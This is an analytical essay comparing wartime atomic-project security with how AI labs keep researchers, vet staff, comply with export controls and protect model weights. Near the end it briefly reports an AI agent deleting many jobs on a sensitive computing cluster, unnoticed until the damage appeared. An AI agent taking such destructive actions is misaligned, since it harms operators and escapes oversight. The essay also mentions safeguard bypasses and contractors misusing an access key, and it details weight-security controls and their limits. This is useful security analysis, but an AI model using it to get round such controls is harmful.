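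Knowledge of what failed is even harder to protect. Suppose a lab spent six months and a lot of computing on a method that didn't work. Its former researcher hears his new colleagues propose the same method and says he would rather try something else. He has saved them six months without describing the lab's work. In principle, such knowledge can be a trade secret, but it is hard to imagine a court ordering him to keep quiet while his new employer repeats the mistake.

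Researchers' skills belong to them, including judging whether a training run is going wrong and knowing which former colleagues are worth hiring. The law lets them use these skills anywhere, and no confidentiality contract can stop them. The boundary between skills and secrets is blurred, which helps the departing researcher in any dispute.

### Why shares hold people only for a while

Since the labs can't forbid people to go, they pay them to stay, mostly in shares that vest over several years.

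A researcher with $20 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would give up $15 million by leaving after one year, so a competitor would have to offer at least that much on top of his normal pay. After three years, it would need to offer only $5 million. New grants and a rising share price both increase the cost of leaving. But a competitor can always offer more, and it gets the researcher's knowledge as well as his work, so he is worth more to it if he knows more valuable secrets. Shares are therefore least reliable for keeping the people whose departure would hurt the lab most.

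Ammon News points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public help them recruit, because new employees can hope their shares will rise in value. But once the shares trade freely, longtime employees can sell their vested shares and may no longer need the job. Draft deferments gave wartime workers a reason to stay that no competitor could match with money.

Pay deters people from moving for slightly better terms, and it may make them more careful, since somebody with $15 million at stake has good reason not to be caught leaking. But it works poorly against a determined bidder that is rich or backed by a foreign government.

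### China's limits on travel

Even in peacetime, China now restricts foreign travel by some AI staff at private companies. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that certain founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. China had long required such approval for nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, and some private AI engineers already had to report their trips.

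*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, describes a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The rule isn't a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted person's family. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May, so nobody outside the government can say how many people are on the list.

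A regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), in force since September 15, lets ministries stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation limits exit bans for some other offences to between six months and three years, but it sets no limit for this one. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they don't have to notify the person if doing so might affect national security.

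Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the regulation as requiring an actual violation, so that officials can't use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the approvals Bloomberg describes must have another basis, especially since the approvals began months before the regulation. An older law lets ministries stop people whose departure may endanger national security, and a phone call from an official may be enough in practice.

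The Chinese government has used exit bans in at least one AI case. After Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while they investigated, the Financial Times reported. The authorities later told Meta to undo the purchase.

These limits are aimed at foreign leaks and didn't stop ByteDance's engineers from going to Tencent. The War Manpower Commission, by contrast, controlled moves between domestic employers and had little to do with foreign travel. For the Chinese government, a secret that passes from ByteDance to Tencent is still in the country, but ByteDance no longer has it to itself.

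### The price of holding people

A travel limit affects people who haven't yet taken the job. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they know anything that would get their travel restricted. China could lose some of its best people this way, though it is too soon for any figures to show it. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should rely on better funding, a sense of civic purpose and careful research security rather than copy the controls.

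The harm to liberty is already visible. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that a Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail his social media was full of warnings about September 15. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator replied that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Requiring a child to get permission for a holiday because of a parent's job goes well beyond what is needed to protect a file.

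An American ban on AI engineers traveling abroad would face a constitutional challenge. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court treated the freedom to travel abroad as part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the government revoke a former CIA officer's passport, but he was openly working to expose the agency's staff. An engineer restricted only for knowing how to train models would have a much better case.

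Such a ban would also miss most of the moves that worry the labs, which are between offices a few miles apart in San Francisco. A wartime release rule would cover those moves, and might well slow the spread of algorithmic secrets more than any contract does. But it would take away employees' one real source of leverage. A researcher who thinks his lab is being reckless can now resign and work somewhere more careful. Under a release rule, he would first need permission from that lab or a government official.

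## Who may work on the project, and who may investigate them?

A lab that can't stop people from leaving has good reason to hire carefully. The Manhattan Project checked almost everybody. New workers filled in a questionnaire about their past jobs, relatives and memberships, and gave fingerprints for the FBI to compare with its records. If a job involved important secrets, agents also searched Army intelligence files and talked to former employers and neighbours. The Army was in a hurry, so many people started work before their checks were finished.

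The agents could keep investigating afterwards. They followed Oppenheimer, tapped his telephone and opened his mail, because his wife, his brother and several of his friends had been Communists. Security officers didn't want to clear him, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to do so regardless of what they had in their files.

Groves also depended on foreigners. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, was a refugee from Germany, and Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, had left Fascist Italy. Groves distrusted the Hungarian-born Szilard so much that in October 1942 he drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War wouldn't sign it. A British team joined from late 1943. Groves accepted Britain's word that it had vetted them all, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who was spying for the Soviet Union.

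The Army usually knew a good deal about the risks it was taking, except with the British. An AI lab takes similar risks but knows much less about them.

### Where AI researchers come from

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Newer figures measure slightly different things. Kraus (2025) reports in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States, and that about a third of all elite researchers come from India or China. Just Security also cites a talent tracker covering papers from NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, which found that 38% of the researchers had earned their first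 degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

These figures don't measure how many researchers are foreign persons, a term that in export law broadly means people who are not citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees. Someone who came from Beijing to study in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years.

The labs don't publish how many of their employees are not US citizens. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of the company's employees were not, including Chinese nationals. She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

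Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This figure is a poor guide to how many foreign persons work there now, because some of the 219 may have left or become permanent residents, and other foreign staff hold different visas.

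Visas give the government some of the power over these employees that the draft gave it over young men. Officials can refuse to renew a visa without proving that its holder did anything wrong. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" in retaliation for its views on AI policy. The government has also proposed ending the 60-day period during which such workers can now remain in the country after losing a job.

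The Trump administration has also tried to make hiring foreign workers more expensive. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for some H-1B petitions, which court orders have blocked, and it has since proposed a separate fee of $103,265, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. These fees are small compared with what a lab pays a leading researcher, but they could matter for more junior staff.

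### What a private employer can't easily check

A lab can't look in the government's intelligence files. The FBI may know that an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, but that information will probably be classified, and privacy law also restricts what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents. An agency can, however, choose to warn a company about a particular threat. Banks and some other regulated employers can get criminal records from the FBI by submitting fingerprints. If a lab takes on classified work, the government will investigate the people assigned to it, but will tell the lab little more than whether they have a clearance. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, also lists help with vetting among the things agencies may offer AI companies.

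Anyone can search the published lists of people under sanctions or export restrictions, but a competent spy service won't send somebody whose name is on one.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 also bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one. Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies can test some contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work. Security firms and drug manufacturers can test certain applicants. Any other company can ask an employee to take a polygraph if it is investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, and the employee had access to what went missing. The company must also have reasonable grounds for suspecting the employee, explain them in writing, and have other evidence before dismissing the employee. California law adds that an employer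 may request a test but not demand one.

OpenAI could perhaps have used this exception after it found the recorder in its conference room, but it couldn't have tested everyone who used the building.

The polygraph ban probably weakens the labs' security less than one might think. If 5 of a lab's 5,000 employees were spies, a test that caught 80% of spies but wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag four spies and about 500 honest employees. The lab would have to investigate all of them without the government's files, and the remaining spy could point to a clean result.

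Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers generally can't reject citizens, recent permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status. They can do so if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General decides that the restriction is essential for doing business with a government agency. They may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen. People on temporary visas don't have this protection, so a lab can usually decline to sponsor a visa.

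But turning away Chinese visa holders while accepting French ones would very likely violate the separate ban on national-origin discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act exempts jobs with security requirements imposed under a federal statute or executive order, but an ordinary job at an AI lab has no such requirements.

Employers can be sued for applying export law too cautiously. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying because it wrongly believed that export law excluded them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

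A lab can't easily investigate people in secret. When an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell that person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", as Just Security reports.

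He has a point, since a real spy would learn which of his contacts the company had found. But the notice and permission rules don't apply when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. A lab can also do the research with its own staff, although it generally has to show the person any public records it finds about him. The law therefore hinders secret screening of every applicant much more than the investigation of a suspect.

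### Hiring people who used to do this for the government

Labs have responded by hiring investigators. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
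| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Some of the people hired for counterintelligence work may never have worked for an intelligence agency. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters there are too few experienced people to meet the demand.

Several of the best-known recruits came from government. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David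 Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA.

The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an internal risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. The work includes searching computer logs for odd behaviour, interviewing people and checking suppliers.

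Anthropic's 56 recruits over three years are about a third of the number the Army's counterintelligence detachment started with, and Anthropic is far smaller than the Manhattan Project was. The labs may therefore have enough investigators by wartime standards, but a former FBI agent loses his powers when he joins a company. He can monitor what an employee does on the company's computers and question him, but he can't tap the employee's home telephone or search his flat. Even with a clearance, he isn't entitled to look up a colleague in his old agency's files.

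These investigators may still catch impostors, because checking whether an applicant attended the university on his CV doesn't require access to secret files. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that it expected more to try.

Companies have a harder time investigating their own bosses. The Army's agents could investigate Oppenheimer because they reported to Groves, not to him. A company's security staff usually have to report a worry about the chief executive to people who work for that executive, unless they can go to the board.

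### The directive of June 12

The government can limit what foreign staff do at a private lab, and it can act much faster than any lab can vet them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports from then on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau doesn't have to consult the public first. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

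Within days of Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main terms were strict:

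- Anthropic needed a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the words quoted by News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
- It had to apply for an individual licence before each such release, and the requirement would last until further notice.
- The rule covered releases inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.
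- The company would face financial and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

The department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, but kept its other models running. Its foreign employees also lost access to the two models. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, had been locked out, but the order didn't apply to him because he has a green card (permanent residence), according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

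Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the same trick made a cyber weapon usable. He said the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

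Whoever was right about the danger, a limit on foreigners was a strange way to deal with it, because an American criminal could have used the trick just as easily. Such a limit makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but they can hire Americans or use accounts in American names.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for the other model, which had more safeguards. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios.

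On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored worldwide access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

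### Exporting something to the next desk

The letter applied to Anthropic's San Francisco offices through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Letting a Brazilian engineer read a controlled file at his desk in California therefore counts as an export to Brazil.

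Unlike classification, export control can cover information that the government neither owns nor paid for. But it restricts only foreign persons. The Brazilian's American colleague can read the same file and discuss it with other Americans, and export law won't stop him from joining a nearby competitor.

A deemed export requires controlled technology and a release of it, and Commerce had trouble with both. The Trump administration had rescinded the Biden administration's rule that put model weights on the list of controlled items. Lutnick therefore relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds against all foreign persons, whatever their country.

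It is also doubtful that using a model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, whereas a customer sees only the model's answers. The bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been less necessary if the law already covered it.

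Commerce could argue that distillation lets a customer extract much of the technology from the model's answers. That argument has some merit, but the rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though a patient expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

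These objections are much weaker for employees who handle the weights directly, because the weights are the technology itself. The government's legal position was therefore probably weakest against foreign customers and strongest against the lab's own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried officials. Similarly, a broad limit on foreign staff could split up teams at security companies and delay repairs, according to a comment in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

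### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have been subject to the deemed-export rule for decades. They usually comply through a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who can use controlled technology and on what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for a commitment from management, physical and computer security, checks on staff, training, and regular reviews of whether the plan works.

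An AI lab has an extra difficulty. At an aircraft maker, the logs can show who opened a controlled drawing. An unreleased model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file, for instance while somebody tests whether it can help design a chemical weapon. Just Security therefore recommends recording what employees ask internal models and what they get back. It also proposes checks that become stricter as people get more access:

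1. For most employees, the lab checks their immigration status and looks for their names on government lists.
2. For people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, it also asks about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
3. For the few who could copy the weights or turn off a model's safeguards, it uses something closer to a clearance investigation. This includes a long questionnaire, questions about foreign influence and money troubles, and checks that continue after hiring.

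On June 12 a lab with such a plan could probably have identified the employees covered by the letter within minutes and kept everyone else working. It would still have needed licences for the foreign employees, and the plan wouldn't have shown which customers were foreign.

Licences are slow because each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. For weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to keep them out of some weapons tests altogether.

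### Exclusion or graded access

Before the June letter, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether. They left the idea out of that month's executive order after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites.

The best argument for excluding foreigners is that a government can put pressure on its own citizens, however honest they are, in ways that are harder to use on other people. It can arrest an engineer when he visits home, or refuse his parents permission to travel. Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and China already restricts travel by some AI workers. The engineer may have answered every question truthfully when the lab hired him and been approached only later. A lab without access to intelligence files has little chance of noticing such an approach.

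Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers in March that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about the company. After Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI in October, the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the investor Shaun Maguire again argued that the industry should focus on hiring citizens. The government mostly follows that policy itself, since it normally gives security clearances only to citizens.

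But Alfozan had a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), so a ban on foreign persons wouldn't have covered him, whether or not he did what the FBI alleges. It also wouldn't have covered Greenglass, the spy in the Special Engineer Detachment, who was an American born in New York. Naturalized citizens may also have parents in China, so a ban meant to address family pressure would have to cover citizens because of where they came from. That policy would be much uglier and much harder to defend in court.

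Excluded researchers would also take everything they remember to other employers. The Army kept Lomanitz under its control after removing him, but if a lab dismisses its Chinese researchers, some may be working in Beijing a few months later. Just Security argues that broad exclusion would help China, which already recruits heavily. Kraus argues much the same, and adds that China is so close behind that it would gain little from stolen methods. This last argument is less convincing if the theft includes a model that can do AI research.

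Graded vetting seems better for nearly all jobs, mainly because it also covers citizens and lets a lab focus on the people who could do the most damage. It depends on the lab asking good questions and on somebody checking the answers, and the government's files would help most with the checking. For the few employees who can copy a full set of weights, a lab could reasonably count a foreign government's hold over their families against them, as clearance officials do, without making citizenship decisive.

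Graded vetting works less well for training methods, because hundreds of people may need to know them. A lab can't put that many people through something like a clearance investigation without badly slowing its research.

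## Could the work be cut off from the outside world?

At Los Alamos, the Army could limit the damage if it had misjudged someone. The people who knew how the bomb worked lived behind a fence on a mesa in New Mexico, and soldiers controlled who and what went in and out.

### How the isolation worked

New scientists reported to an office at 109 East Palace in Santa Fe, which sent them up to the mesa. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis received such cryptic directions that he first had to search another building for an unmarked door. A fence 9½ feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the Technical Area, and a second fence enclosed the whole town. Military police guarded the gates, and the colour of a worker's badge showed which areas he could enter.

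The National Park Service says even children wore badges. Families had schools, a hospital and a general store inside the fence. Most of their mail came to PO Box 1663, Santa Fe, and LANL says the address also appeared on birth certificates and driver's licences.

Until autumn 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. After that they could make local trips, though officially not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. The Army made exceptions. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, regularly visited his wife in an Albuquerque sanatorium. Intelligence agents watched the nearby towns. Scientists needed permission from Oppenheimer and the security office to visit other laboratories, and famous scientists travelled under false names. In *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves (1943) asked Oppenheimer not to fly, and not to drive more than a few miles.

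The security office listened to some long-distance telephone calls and read every telegram. From December 1943, censors also read personal mail. McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* describes how residents posted their letters unsealed and a censor read each one, then either sealed it and sent it on or returned it to the writer. According to the Nuclear Museum, residents could not say where they lived, whom they lived with or what they did. Feynman and his wife liked to write to each other in code, so they had to enclose a key, which the censor destroyed before forwarding the letter.

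Los Alamos staff could write to and telephone people outside, but they had to assume that somebody was checking. Tschirhart and Stockton exaggerate when they write that staff weren't allowed any communication with the outside world.

Oppenheimer wanted the scientists to talk freely to each other, and he accepted that this meant tight controls on leaks to the outside. Groves complained about the laboratory's weekly colloquium, where scientists heard about one another's work, but he let it continue for scientific staff. The isolation therefore made some of the research easier, but the open discussion it allowed also let Fuchs and another Soviet spy, the young physicist Theodore Hall, learn a great deal.

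### Was it legal to open the mail?

The legal basis for censoring the scientists' domestic mail was weak. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the president censor communications between the United States and foreign countries, but not a letter from New Mexico to New Jersey. The Supreme Court had held in *Ex parte Jackson* (1878) that officials need a warrant to open sealed letters in the domestic mail. The Army could censor its own soldiers' letters as a matter of discipline, but most of the scientists and their families were civilians.

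The Army relied on the staff's consent to censor their mail. Feynman later recalled that domestic censorship was illegal, so the staff "volunteered" to leave their outgoing envelopes open and let censors read incoming mail. Groves claimed in his memoirs that some scientists had asked for official censorship after rumours that somebody was already opening their letters.

A scientist who refused might have lost his job and his family's home, so it is hard to call this consent entirely free. The people who wrote to Los Alamos hadn't agreed to anything. The physicist Bob Carter once received a letter from his mother with large pieces cut out, and Oppenheimer told the security officer never to do that again. Elsewhere, the FBI quietly read the mail of selected resident aliens without their consent, with the Post Office's help, according to Prologue Magazine.

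### Keeping people ignorant instead

The Army couldn't isolate Oak Ridge and Hanford in the same way. Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents by 1945, and many other workers commuted from Knoxville and the surrounding countryside. Hanford's construction camp held about 45,000 people at its peak. Both sites had guards, badges and some censorship. But thousands of people left every month and could talk about whatever they had seen, so the Army protected its secrets mainly by telling workers very little.

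Operators at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant hardly needed to know what their machines did to run them well. Many were young women just out of high school. Their supervisors taught them to turn knobs to keep a needle within a certain range, but didn't tell them the machines were separating uranium isotopes. Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, later described a contest in which they produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate odd readings.

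Secrecy was sometimes dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Feynman went to warn them, and had to insist that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people running it knew how the material behaved.

An AI lab can also keep secrets from its electricians and receptionists, and probably from most of the contractors who label its data. But people who don't know a secret may still be able to reach it over a network. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they didn't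 get the weights.

### Why distance does less for a lab

Plutonium could leave Hanford only if someone carried it out, but a model's weights can be copied over a network to another continent without anyone leaving the lab.

A remote site would also be hard to staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo responded to this kind of worry by saying that the strictest isolation would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models.

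Moving those groups would still leave copies of the weights in cloud companies' data centres. In February 2026 Anthropic listed its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Some government users already have a more isolated arrangement. Anthropic's Claude Gov models run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and have to work inside accredited networks. A lab can't serve millions of ordinary customers that way.

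### What an employer may watch

A lab can watch nearly everything on its own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bans intercepting other people's messages, with exceptions for consent and for companies that run their own email systems. If a lab tells its staff in writing that it monitors company laptops and accounts, it can usually record which files they open, read their work messages and look for unusual behaviour. It can also put cameras in its offices.

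California adds some limits. Everyone on a confidential telephone call has to agree before anyone records it, and employers can't film in toilets or changing rooms. Companies can search employees' bags as they leave, but in 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that Apple had to pay shop workers for the time they spent waiting for these searches.

The lab has little power over an employee's own accounts and home. It can't break into his personal email or secretly put a tracker on his car. California employers can't demand passwords to personal social media, although they can ask for relevant posts when investigating misconduct. Federal labour law restricts spying on employees who are organizing a union. In Britain and Ireland, data protection law requires employers to show that their monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

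A lab can make employees promise to report foreign trips and contacts, but it can't read their letters to check whether they have left anything out.

### Five levels of protection

Labs have other controls that wartime security officers lacked. RAND (2024) sorted them into five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers that each level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | One of the measures added |
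|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logging in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keeping weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Letting staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limiting outgoing data in hardware |
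| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Putting the weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies can now use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running finished models. Training a new model under the same protection is harder, because researchers constantly change the code and data.

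Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for a whole lab in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force that consulted the labs' security staff. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in "enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Staff could work in San Francisco instead of moving to an isolated town. Their rooms would be windowless and shielded, with guarded entrances and encrypted links to the data centres.

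### How the technical controls work

**Access logs.** Patrols at Los Alamos found about thirty unsecured documents a week, but they couldn't tell who had read them. A lab's computers can record every time someone opens a file, and software can flag an engineer who downloads far more than usual. But the logs have to cover everyone. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters. The employee who started the agent was outside the logging system, so Anthropic learned of it only because of the damage.

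**Limits on outgoing data.** A physical device caps how much data can leave the enclave each second, even if a hacker controls every computer inside. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than six years. The same connection could carry roughly 2,500 tokens of text a second, which is enough for a group of researchers but far too little for a product with millions of users. The cap would not stop short secrets from leaking, since half a page describing a secret training method could get out in about a fifth of a second.

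Under two-person approval, one employee asks to move or open the weights, and a second has to agree. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can use it alone. In the draft SL5 standard, at least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two-person approval makes theft by a lone spy much harder, but it fails if the two collude or if the second approves every request out of habit.

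**Encryption in hardware.** This control matters most when another company owns the data centre:

1. The lab sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. The AI chip sends back a signed report proving that it is genuine and is running approved software. Only then does the lab release the key.
3. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts anything sensitive before it leaves.

The cloud company's staff can then maintain the machines without being able to read the weights. Today's chips don't fully achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor for part of the protection, and that vendors don't claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attacks.

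### What the labs say they have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic described new protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, and said they were meant to stop non-state attackers. Its February 2026 report listed ten controls, but their scope still excluded states that specifically target the company. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which includes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

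In August Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet withstand nation-state attackers, according to rud.is. It also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow as labs made distillation and other ways of copying models harder.

Google DeepMind set a new "Security Level 2+" standard for misuse risks in April 2026. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Setting the standard doesn't prove that the company has met it.

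*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs at roughly SL3. That rating looks slightly too high for Anthropic, since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

### The price of an air gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that air-gapped networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security to test how much the security would reduce productivity, but it had done little on the corresponding physical security. It planned to put some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

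Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the cost, but the draft SL5 standard shows where the delays would come from. Researchers would have to submit code, wait for tests and get it signed instead of typing it directly into a machine that holds the weights. Screening would delay new data from outside. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, so a training run spread across several sites might depend on people carrying encrypted drives between them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange as one possibility, but admit that such training may be infeasible.

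They do allow faster work elsewhere on the isolated network. AI models could write and run experiments there without a full human review each time, as long as the experiments didn't touch the weights directly.

A full air gap would also prevent ordinary customers from using the model. A lab might accept this once it earned more by using its best model for research than for answering customers' questions, while still selling access to an older model.

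If isolation slowed research by a quarter, the lab would do nine months' work in a year, and a competitor six months behind, with no such restrictions, would catch up in two years. A single theft of the weights could wipe out most of that lead at once. Whether the air gap is worth it depends largely on how likely such a theft is, which the lab doesn't know. Labs do sometimes accept delays for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training while it strengthened safeguards. But an air gap would slow research for as long as it was in place.

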